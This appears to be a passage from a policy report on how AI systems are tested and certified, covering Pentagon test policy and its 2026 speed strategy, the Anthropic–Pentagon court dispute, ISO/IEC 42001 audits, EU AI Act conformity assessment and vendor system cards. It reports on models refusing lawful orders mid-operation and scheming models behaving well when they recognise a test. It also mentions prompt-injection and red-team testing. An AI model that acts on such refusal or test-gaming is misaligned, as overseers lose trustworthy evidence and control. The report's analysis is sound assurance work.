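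Operational testing comes late, when changes are expensive. Guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also covers earlier work. It separates tests of the model, the system that contains it, how people work with the system, and the system in operations. The drone tool could pass the model tests but fail the tests of how people work with it if analysts trusted it so much that they stopped checking doubtful images. A vendor can do much of the model testing alone, but it needs the army's equipment for the system tests and the army's people for the rest.

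*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. A programme on this pathway first writes a set of plans, including a test strategy, and then develops and delivers the software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis, researchers at Purdue University, invented two programmes, one for an AI system and one for ordinary software, and followed each one step by step through the planning phase. At each point where a programme had to write a document or make a decision, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support on matters important to AI.

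The rules worked well for cyber security and for building software in separate parts. They gave weak guidance or none on managing training data, tracing a model's behaviour to its origins, deciding when to retrain a model, and responding if its performance drifts as conditions change. Other documents, including the Chief Digital and AI Office's guidance, fill some of these gaps. But a programme office has to find those documents and work out how they apply, because the plans it must write do not require the information. Lugo and Davis therefore expect practice to depend on local interpretation. They recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the required documents so that a team would have to address these questions to complete its plans.

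Their method tests only the written rules, and a team might do more than the rules require or ignore them. Even clear rules help only if somebody has the skill and time to follow them. The British directive, JSP 936, puts many of the same requirements in one place and makes them compulsory, yet British interviewees still described practice as immature.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's leaders have since decided to save time. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". The department, he wrote, had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

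The strategy requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to do so a "primary procurement criterion". Managers of the leading AI projects must report how fast they deploy. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board therefore cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law, but it may be able to waive departmental guidance. Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

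Testing appears in a list headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth regarded some testing requirements as obstacles, although "blockers to" testing could also mean obstacles that slow testing down.

There are serious arguments for the strategy. An army that waits a year for a fully tested model may face an enemy that has used a better one for months. Commercial models also improve so quickly that a tested version may be less capable and less robust than its untested replacement. Field use also produces evidence that a laboratory cannot. Hegseth wanted operators to try new systems and report back "within days not years", and wanted funding to go mainly to the systems that they used and that helped their missions.

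The worked example assumed that the army loses nothing by refusing the drone tool, but Hegseth argues that it can lose a lot. Accepting the tool untested would lose the army 1 unit on average. If going without it would lose 5 units, perhaps because the enemy has a similar tool, the army should accept it untested rather than refuse it. But an army that tests first and refuses only the tools that fail gains about 5.9 units on average, nearly 7 more than if it had accepted every tool untested. It should skip the test only if it would lose more than that from the delay, so urgency is a much stronger reason to speed up tests than to skip them.

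Field feedback also reveals some faults more readily than others. Operators will soon notice that a tool is slow or often wrong, but in a few weeks of use they are unlikely to discover that it fails badly once in 100,000 cases, or that it fails only when an enemy has prepared for it. The 30-day rule therefore makes the department more dependent on evidence gathered by others before a model's release, much of it by the vendor. A later section covers whether such priorities also lead operators to neglect misalignment.

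### Cuts to the operational test office

By the time of the strategy, Hegseth had already cut the staff of DOT&E. On 27 May 2025 he ordered the office to remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. He estimated this would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said a review had found that some of the office's work did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops.

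The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. (Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126, of which 106 were filled.) Posts covering land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and then rose only to 5, while those in the cyber programme fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

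By these figures, the office had about half its former posts and about two-thirds of its former programmes in early 2026. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that nobody had recorded.

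That warning comes from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not report any weapon reaching troops with a fault that the old office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find, since a smaller office also records fewer faults. The staff also worried that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress might need to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes. The cuts affected oversight of all kinds of weapons, and GAO did not assess AI separately. Because the office oversees operational tests, however, a growing number of AI-enabled weapons will add to its work.

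### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the cases so far, the vendor wanted to sell and the operator had to decide whether the product was good enough. These roles were partly reversed in 2026, when Anthropic told the Pentagon that its Claude models were not reliable enough for some military uses, and the Pentagon objected to the company having a say.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses".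 Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's case rested partly on its own testing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that the restrictions came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. In a public statement, Anthropic accepted that weapons that select and engage targets without a human might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current models were too unreliable to control them. It had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible,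 a political judgement that testing Claude could not settle.

The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the department wanted to decide for itself, within the law, whether Claude was ready for the disputed uses, and was not claiming that it was.

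Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

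Anthropic was worried that Claude might help to kill the wrong person, while the department was also worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. A test of how often Claude misidentifies targets does not measure how often it will refuse to help, and making the model more cautious may reduce the first kind of failure but increase the second.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect military systems from sabotage and similar threats. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed, partly about how much the department could learn from its own tests. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also test every new version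 before use, without Anthropic's supervision. Judge Rita Lin noted that the department's record did not explain why those tests would miss hidden biases or a decline in performance. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

On 27 August Lin set aside the first designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had misapplied the law. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company's products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

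On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model did not reassure them. Bot Mutiny reports their reasoning that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. They also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and that a contractor which openly enforces its restrictions engages in neither.

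The majority's point about new versions has some merit, because tests of one model are weak evidence about the next. But it would apply to any vendor the department distrusted, and the answer in JSP 936 is to test again after each change. The Pentagon's 30-day target leaves less time to do that.

Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a department which did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the department had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force in November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing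 in the middle of that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

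## Certifiers and what a certificate attests

A certifier decides on behalf of people who did not attend the audit, whereas an army can test a tool on its own ranges before deciding whether to use it. Those people may want to compare certificates from companies in different countries. The comparison is meaningful only if a second competent auditor, given the same evidence, would probably have reached the same verdict. Certifiers therefore favour evidence that is written down, that someone else could gather again, and that means the same thing across audits.

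ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, builds a preference for written evidence into the certification procedure. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that accredits certifiers, reproduces the standard's requirements. Auditors must not decide whether to grant the certificate, and if the client appeals, someone who took no part in the audit or the decision must hear the case. Because the people deciding the certificate and the appeal were not at the audit, an observation that nobody wrote down cannot influence them. Auditors must also record each failing, called a nonconformity, with the specific requirement it breaches and the evidence for it.

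These rules protect clients from an auditor's whims, but they also exclude useful evidence. An auditor who senses that the drone vendor's engineers have grown complacent cannot fail the vendor for it unless the engineers have breached a requirement. An auditor would have found it just as hard to write up the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour in a model also fit the rules badly, because one skilled tester may find a fault in an afternoon that another misses in a month, and there is often no agreed pass mark. Yet these searches may provide the only evidence about a new danger. A certifier may therefore set aside evidence that ought to change its estimate of p, the probability that the system is unsound, because it could not defend that evidence to a colleague.

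### A certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. A drone vendor, for example, might want a certificate showing that it meets these requirements.

A vendor seeking certification begins by writing a scope statement, which lists the activities, products and sites the certificate will cover. A vendor with one team that builds a drone tool and another that sells face recognition could submit only the first team. It could not leave out the handling of the drone tool's training data, because the certifier has to check that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that its certificate covers its AI management process for a specified list of services,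 and that customers who build on those services do not become certified by doing so.

Next the vendor chooses its controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The vendor compares the list with its own risk assessment, then writes a "statement of applicability" that says which controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. The certificate must cite the version of this statement it is based on, but someone who sees only the certificate will not learn which controls were left out.

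The vendor must also assess how the tool could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A proper assessment would cover the farmer under the flight path by considering what happens when the tool mistakes a tractor for a military truck. But the vendor writes the assessment and doesn't have to consult the farmer, and the standard sets no level of harm that would rule the product out.

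The audit has two stages. The British certification body LRQA, in its client guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, describes the first as a visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor reviews the documents, questions senior managers about the company's aims and checks that the chosen controls address the risks the company has identified. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* notes that companies can commission a readiness review beforehand to find gaps, though the standard does not require one.

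In the second stage, auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. If the vendor's procedure calls for a second engineer to approve every update to the model, the auditors pick some updates and ask to see the approvals. One missing approval would probably count as a minor nonconformity, while no approval procedure would be a major one. LRQA's auditors can recommend a certificate despite minor nonconformities if the client has proposed how to correct them, but a major one delays approval until a follow-up audit.

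LRQA warns clients that, because auditors work from samples, finding no problem does not mean that there is none. If 2 of a vendor's last 40 updates went out without approval and the auditors examine 5 of the 40 at random, they will miss both lapses about three times in four.

The "functional testing" in LRQA's list of checks means testing controls, committees, risk assessments and the handling of complaints, rather than running the AI system to measure how well it works. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, describes the second stage as confirming that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". If the drone vendor made it an objective to miss no more than 20 vehicles in 100, and achieved it, the auditors could ask whether its risk assessment justified such a lax target, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

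After certification, auditors return at least once a year, and LRQA normally visits every six months. They review complaints, changes to the system and whether earlier failings have been corrected, and every three years they repeat something close to a full audit. The vendor may release several versions of its model between visits without losing the certificate, because it covers how the vendor manages its models rather than any particular version.

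### Checking the certifier

Accreditation means that a higher body, usually a national one, checks certifiers. It gives buyers some reason to trust a certifier they have never heard of. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

Under the text that NABCB reproduces, an auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits. Team leaders should have learned from somebody who has conducted at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Because few such people existed in 2025, experience of information security audits can substitute for those audits for up to two years after the year of publication. These qualifications are reasonable for judging whether a company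 follows its procedures, but they fall well short of what an auditor would need to judge an argument that a model is incapable of scheming.

As a group, the audit team must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed affected people back to the part of the management system that failed. This gives auditors a reason to look beyond the client's own interests, but only if someone has recorded the incident.

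A client may ask to withhold source code, raw data or other sensitive records. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access.

Most of the impartiality rules are meant to stop certifiers from auditing their own work. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. Its auditors may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a particular solution. People who have advised a client normally must wait two years before auditing it. The certifier must also consult interested parties about threats to its impartiality, without letting any single interest dominate. The examples given of interested parties include consumer organisations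 as well as clients and trade associations. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, an incentive that a later section covers.

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers partly by watching their auditors at work. In September 2025, UKAS, the British accreditation body, was observing audits in the UK, the USA, China and India. Seven certifiers, including LRQA, were close to completing its accreditation process, and twelve more had applications in progress.

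### Anthropic's certificate of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that its AI management system had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance, which also certified AWS, issued the certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the USA. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets detailed requirements for AI auditors, was not published until six months after the announcement.

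Anthropic called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems, which fairly describes what such an audit examines. The company listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of the framework. A reader could easily mistake this statement about the company for one about Claude. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a procedure for testing its models, keeps the results and acts on them. But auditors of a management system do not repeat the tests, and their certificate does not attest that Claude passed. The certificate is therefore very weak evidence about whether Claude would deceive a user or help somebody make a weapon.

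Certification rules are meant to prevent this confusion. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients to put a certifier's mark on a product or its packaging.

Anthropic hoped that the certificate would reassure both its partners and the public about its commitment to safety, but it is more useful to partners. A help page about Anthropic's commercial products lists the certificate beside two information security credentials, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A corporate customer may need all three before it can sign a contract, and it can also do its own testing. A member of the public can learn from the certificate only that Anthropic has an audited process for managing the risks of its models, not how dangerous the next model will be.

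An audit of this kind could still test something the public cares about. LRQA's definition of a major nonconformity includes situations that raise significant doubt about whether an organisation can achieve its "public commitments". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains such commitments, including on testing for dangerous capabilities. If Schellman applied a similar definition, and the policy fell within the certificate's scope, its auditors could examine whether Anthropic was following the policy. Outsiders can ask for a certificate's scope and whether it is still valid, but they would not see the auditors' findings unless the client agreed to release the confidential audit report.

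### Standards that ask for an argument about the product

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation, first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. A developer that follows it must write a safety case arguing that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use, with evidence such as hazard analyses, simulations and road tests. The standard lists many topics for the case to address, including how the vehicle recognises that it has left its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in). A developer that considers a required topic irrelevant must explain why.

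UL 4600 doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so the developer must also justify, in its safety case, the level of risk it accepts. Once vehicles are on the road, the developer must track indicators that would reveal a false assumption, such as more frequent near misses than predicted. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, but the assessor can work for the developer if sufficiently separate from the project. The standard is voluntary, and in 2025 no US federal rule required developers to use it.

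A UL 4600 assessment can therefore address what a passenger or pedestrian would ask, which is whether this vehicle is safe enough where it operates. However, assessments are hard to compare because every safety case is different.

Aviation has kept its certificates more comparable by using assurance levels, which tie the amount of evidence to the consequences of failure. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a program whose failure could cause a crash is level A and must meet 71 objectives, while one whose failure would have only minor effects is level D and must meet 26. At level A, tests must show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself, and developers trace the code back to written requirements.

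Assessors learn little about a neural network by testing every line of its code or tracing the code to requirements. The code is mostly repeated arithmetic, so tests can run every line without showing what the network has learned. The network also has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

Adler and Klaes found the same difficulty in industrial machinery, where standards set the precautions a developer must take according to safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a safety function should fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. In 2022, they put the error rate of models on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, so even the best models would fail ten times too often. A whole system can be more reliable than its classifier, for example if a second sensor catches the errors, but then somebody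 has to argue that the two will not fail together. Adler and Klaes concluded that a table of precautions for each level would not work for AI and proposed assurance cases instead.

Aviation bodies have tried to keep the levels and write new objectives for the learned parts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". The developer defines the operational design domain, shows that the training data cover it and that the model performs well on data it has not seen, and then checks that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware. EASA published guidance on this approach in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and opened a consultation on detailed specifications in November 2025. A joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, was still a draft in 2025. A regulator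 also has to approve the aircraft, but regulators delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Before selling a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider (roughly, the vendor) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The Act calls this conformity assessment. In some cases the provider does the assessment alone, and in others it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as the army's drone tool. General-purpose models such as Claude have separate rules and a code of practice.

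The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the division of work. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, changed the rules for AI in regulated products and postponed the dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
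| Biometric systems, where standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The recruitment tool in CDEI's example belongs in the third row. The developer checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration, so a rejected applicant depends on a first-party assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to such uses, but must first weigh how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

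A notified body, where one is involved, examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documents for the particular AI system. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which is not tied to any one product. According to Annex VII on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This makes it harder to try several assessors at once and keep the most lenient. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

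Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A provider of biometric systems that follows the standard can also forgo assessment by a notified body. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a provider either benefit, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

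The new dates are partly due to delays in these standards. The European Parliament and Council also blamed member states for being slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay therefore gives vendors 16 more months to release hiring tools that may never need an assessment.

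The amendments confirm that a manufacturer of a regulated product does not need to involve a notified body merely because the product contains high-risk AI. If the law on that product lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, the manufacturer may do so, provided it also follows harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

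In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) object to how heavily the Act relies on product law. They work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires third-party assessment. Legislators decided which products needed it by considering familiar dangers, such as electric shocks or crushed fingers. A product that was harmless until somebody added AI to it could therefore escape the high-risk rules. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that AI in vehicles has no conformity assessment under the Act, because vehicles are among the products that their own laws regulate separately.

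The amendments moved machinery into that group. The Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028, and take them into account when making aviation rules for AI safety components. The amendments also narrow "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features meant only for convenience or efficiency no longer count. This spares many harmless products the paperwork but gives vendors a reason to describe features as conveniences.

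### Who writes the standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves much of the decision about what that means to standards committees. For a hiring tool, their choices can determine how many wrongful rejections a vendor may treat as normal, which is a political question as well as a technical one.

ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 come from a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. ISO (2025) explains in the foreword to 42006 that national standards bodies take part through technical committees, and that other international organisations, including non-governmental ones, take part in liaison with ISO and IEC. The harmonised standards for the AI Act come from a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, where national standards bodies again cast the votes. EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage consumer groups, trade unions and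 environmental organisations to participate, and the EU pays some of these groups' costs. The groups can comment on drafts and argue in meetings, but they cannot vote.

Time is a further obstacle, because drafting can take years and members are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for them to attend. A large AI company can spare someone for that long much more easily than a tenants' association can. Companies do bring knowledge that the committees need, since requirements don't protect anyone if engineers can't carry them out. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short of the law, but only after the participants have chosen what to measure.

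ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, a 31-page standard, and AWS says that sales help fund the development of standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That reasoning does not extend to a voluntary international standard, so a farmer who wanted to know what the drone vendor's auditors had checked would have to buy the standard.

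### Box-ticking and the case for auditing processes

A company could hire a consultant to write its procedures, train its staff to produce the right records and pass every audit without changing how it decides to release a model. Certifiers' preference for written evidence makes this easier, because a record of a meeting looks much the same whether or not anyone there was prepared to stop the release. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had become a paperwork exercise of this kind.

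Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check every document a safety standard requires, but the standard leaves implicit the argument that those documents show the product is safe. That argument may rest on old assumptions, for example that safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine. If a robot has to predict where a worker will walk, even an honest company can supply every required document and still have a dangerous robot.

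Claims about a product depend on how the vendor built and tested it. The drone tool's miss rate, for example, can be trusted only if the vendor used correct labels and kept the test images out of the training data. A buyer cannot check this from the result, but an auditor with access to the vendor's records can. The records can also show whether the vendor disclosed its results selectively. If the vendor's procedures require a log of every test run, an auditor can find out how many attempts came before the pass the vendor announced.

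This is a good argument for auditing processes, but not for treating the audit as evidence that the product is safe, because a vendor can keep a perfect log of tests that were too easy. The log also helps the army only if someone tells the army what is in it, and the confidentiality rules leave that decision to the vendor.

An EU notified body combines the two kinds of evidence when it examines a quality management system together with the documents for a particular product. According to ISO, certifiers can also build ISO/IEC 42006 into schemes that certify AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme needs a product requirement to certify against. An army could write one for the drone tool by specifying a miss rate, a type of terrain and a set of test images. A requirement that a model will not scheme would be far harder to write, because a scheming model might behave well whenever it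 recognised the test.

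## Vendors and the evidence they publish

Few agreed requirements exist for a model's most dangerous abilities, so the developers of the most advanced models have written their own. They decide which abilities would be too dangerous to release without protection, test for them and publish a version of the results. They also publish separate documents for customers about security, privacy and performance.

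### What customers ask for

Suppose a bank wants to use Claude to draft letters to its customers. Its security team will probably ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the vendor protects the data it holds. A Type 1 report covers the design of those protections on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months and lists any failures. The accountants check things like how quickly the vendor removes access from staff who leave, but not whether the letters Claude writes are correct.

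The bank's lawyers will want to know how long the vendor keeps the bank's text and whether it trains models on it. They may also want an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the bank's costs if somebody sues over a letter that copied copyrighted text. Managers will ask about uptime. A promise of 99.9 per cent uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and the usual remedy for missing it is a credit on the bill.

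Buyers use all this evidence to decide on a purchase, and bad results soon hurt the vendor. A SOC 2 report with serious exceptions can delay a contract, and customers notice an outage immediately. The bank can also try Claude on old letters before it signs.

Benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of tasks, are less useful to the bank than their precision suggests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises 98 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Neither score measures how well the model writes to a customer in debt. According to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told a conference for accountants that the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards were "very generic". He considered them useful first steps but thought buyers had to test a system in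 their own environment for their own purpose.

The launch page also advertises a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to judge how dangerous its models are. A security firm may want the highest-scoring model, while a hospital with old software has reason to worry about it.

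### Anthropic's pages for business customers

Anthropic's online trust centre offers customers the company's security documents, including its SOC 2 report and ISO certificates. Outside firms did the assessments behind these documents using published methods, but they assessed the company rather than any particular model.

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model that most customers can buy. Anthropic says it tests its models extensively, and refers customers to the system card for the results. It warns that safeguards will send many questions about cyber security and biology to less capable models, which matters to a laboratory deciding whether to subscribe. Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

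Many businesses would prefer a vendor to keep none of their data. The retention rule takes away some of their privacy but helps Anthropic catch people who misuse the model, so much of the benefit goes to people outside the contract. However, the rule is a term of sale rather than a test result, and nothing in the trust centre's attestations or on the product page could have stopped the model's release.

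### What developers publish about severe risk

A safety framework is a developer's policy for handling the most dangerous abilities its models might acquire. It usually sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger protection. A system card reports the tests of one model, and a risk report assesses the company's models together. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, for example, covers its models as of 15 July.

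Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. Some governments now require them, and Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Regulators, researchers, journalists and rival companies read the documents, but a customer such as a bank's purchasing department is unlikely to read 200 pages about viruses and misaligned models.

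This evidence mainly informs the vendor's decision about whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. But a system card normally comes out with the model, so outsiders read the evidence after the vendor has decided. A regulator can still investigate and a customer can still refuse to buy.

After a bad test result, a vendor usually adds protections or narrows access. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 but publicly reported the model's tests in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cyber security. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI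 still released the model in September, with stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring.

### One system card as evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is about 210 pages long. The two names refer to one model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cyber security, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic released a successor, version 5.2, in November.

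Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside contributors included METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked the model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The table sorts some of the main claims by the audience with the most reason to care about them. Its last column shows whether a bad result could have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's frameworks.

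| Claim | Main audience | Evidence | Outside contribution | Threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an earlier model on coding at about half the cost | Customers | Benchmark scores | Outsiders wrote some benchmarks | No |
| Resists instructions hidden in emails and web pages | Customers and people whose data they hold | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | Gray Swan built and ran the test | No |
| Shows little social bias | Affected public | 100% on ambiguous questions, 89.9% on clear ones | Public benchmark, run by Anthropic | No |
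| Cannot replace the rare experts needed for novel biological or chemical weapons | Affected public | Expert panels, team exercise, design tasks | Outside experts took part; Dyno scored the design tasks | Yes |
| Cannot automate Anthropic's research | Affected public | Staff experience, internal measures | METR assessment over 10 business days | Yes |
| Has not conclusively shown that it can run manipulation campaigns on its own | Affected public | Eight attempts per scenario at the highest difficulty | None described | Yes |

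Many of the results are detailed enough to be useful. For example, Anthropic measured how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests in seven languages. The rate was 94.67 per cent through the programming interface without instructions, and 99.53 per cent on the company's own website, where the model has standing instructions on how to behave. A business that built on the bare interface would see about 11 times as many failures as the website. Anthropic says it graded strictly and left out some of the protections that real users have.

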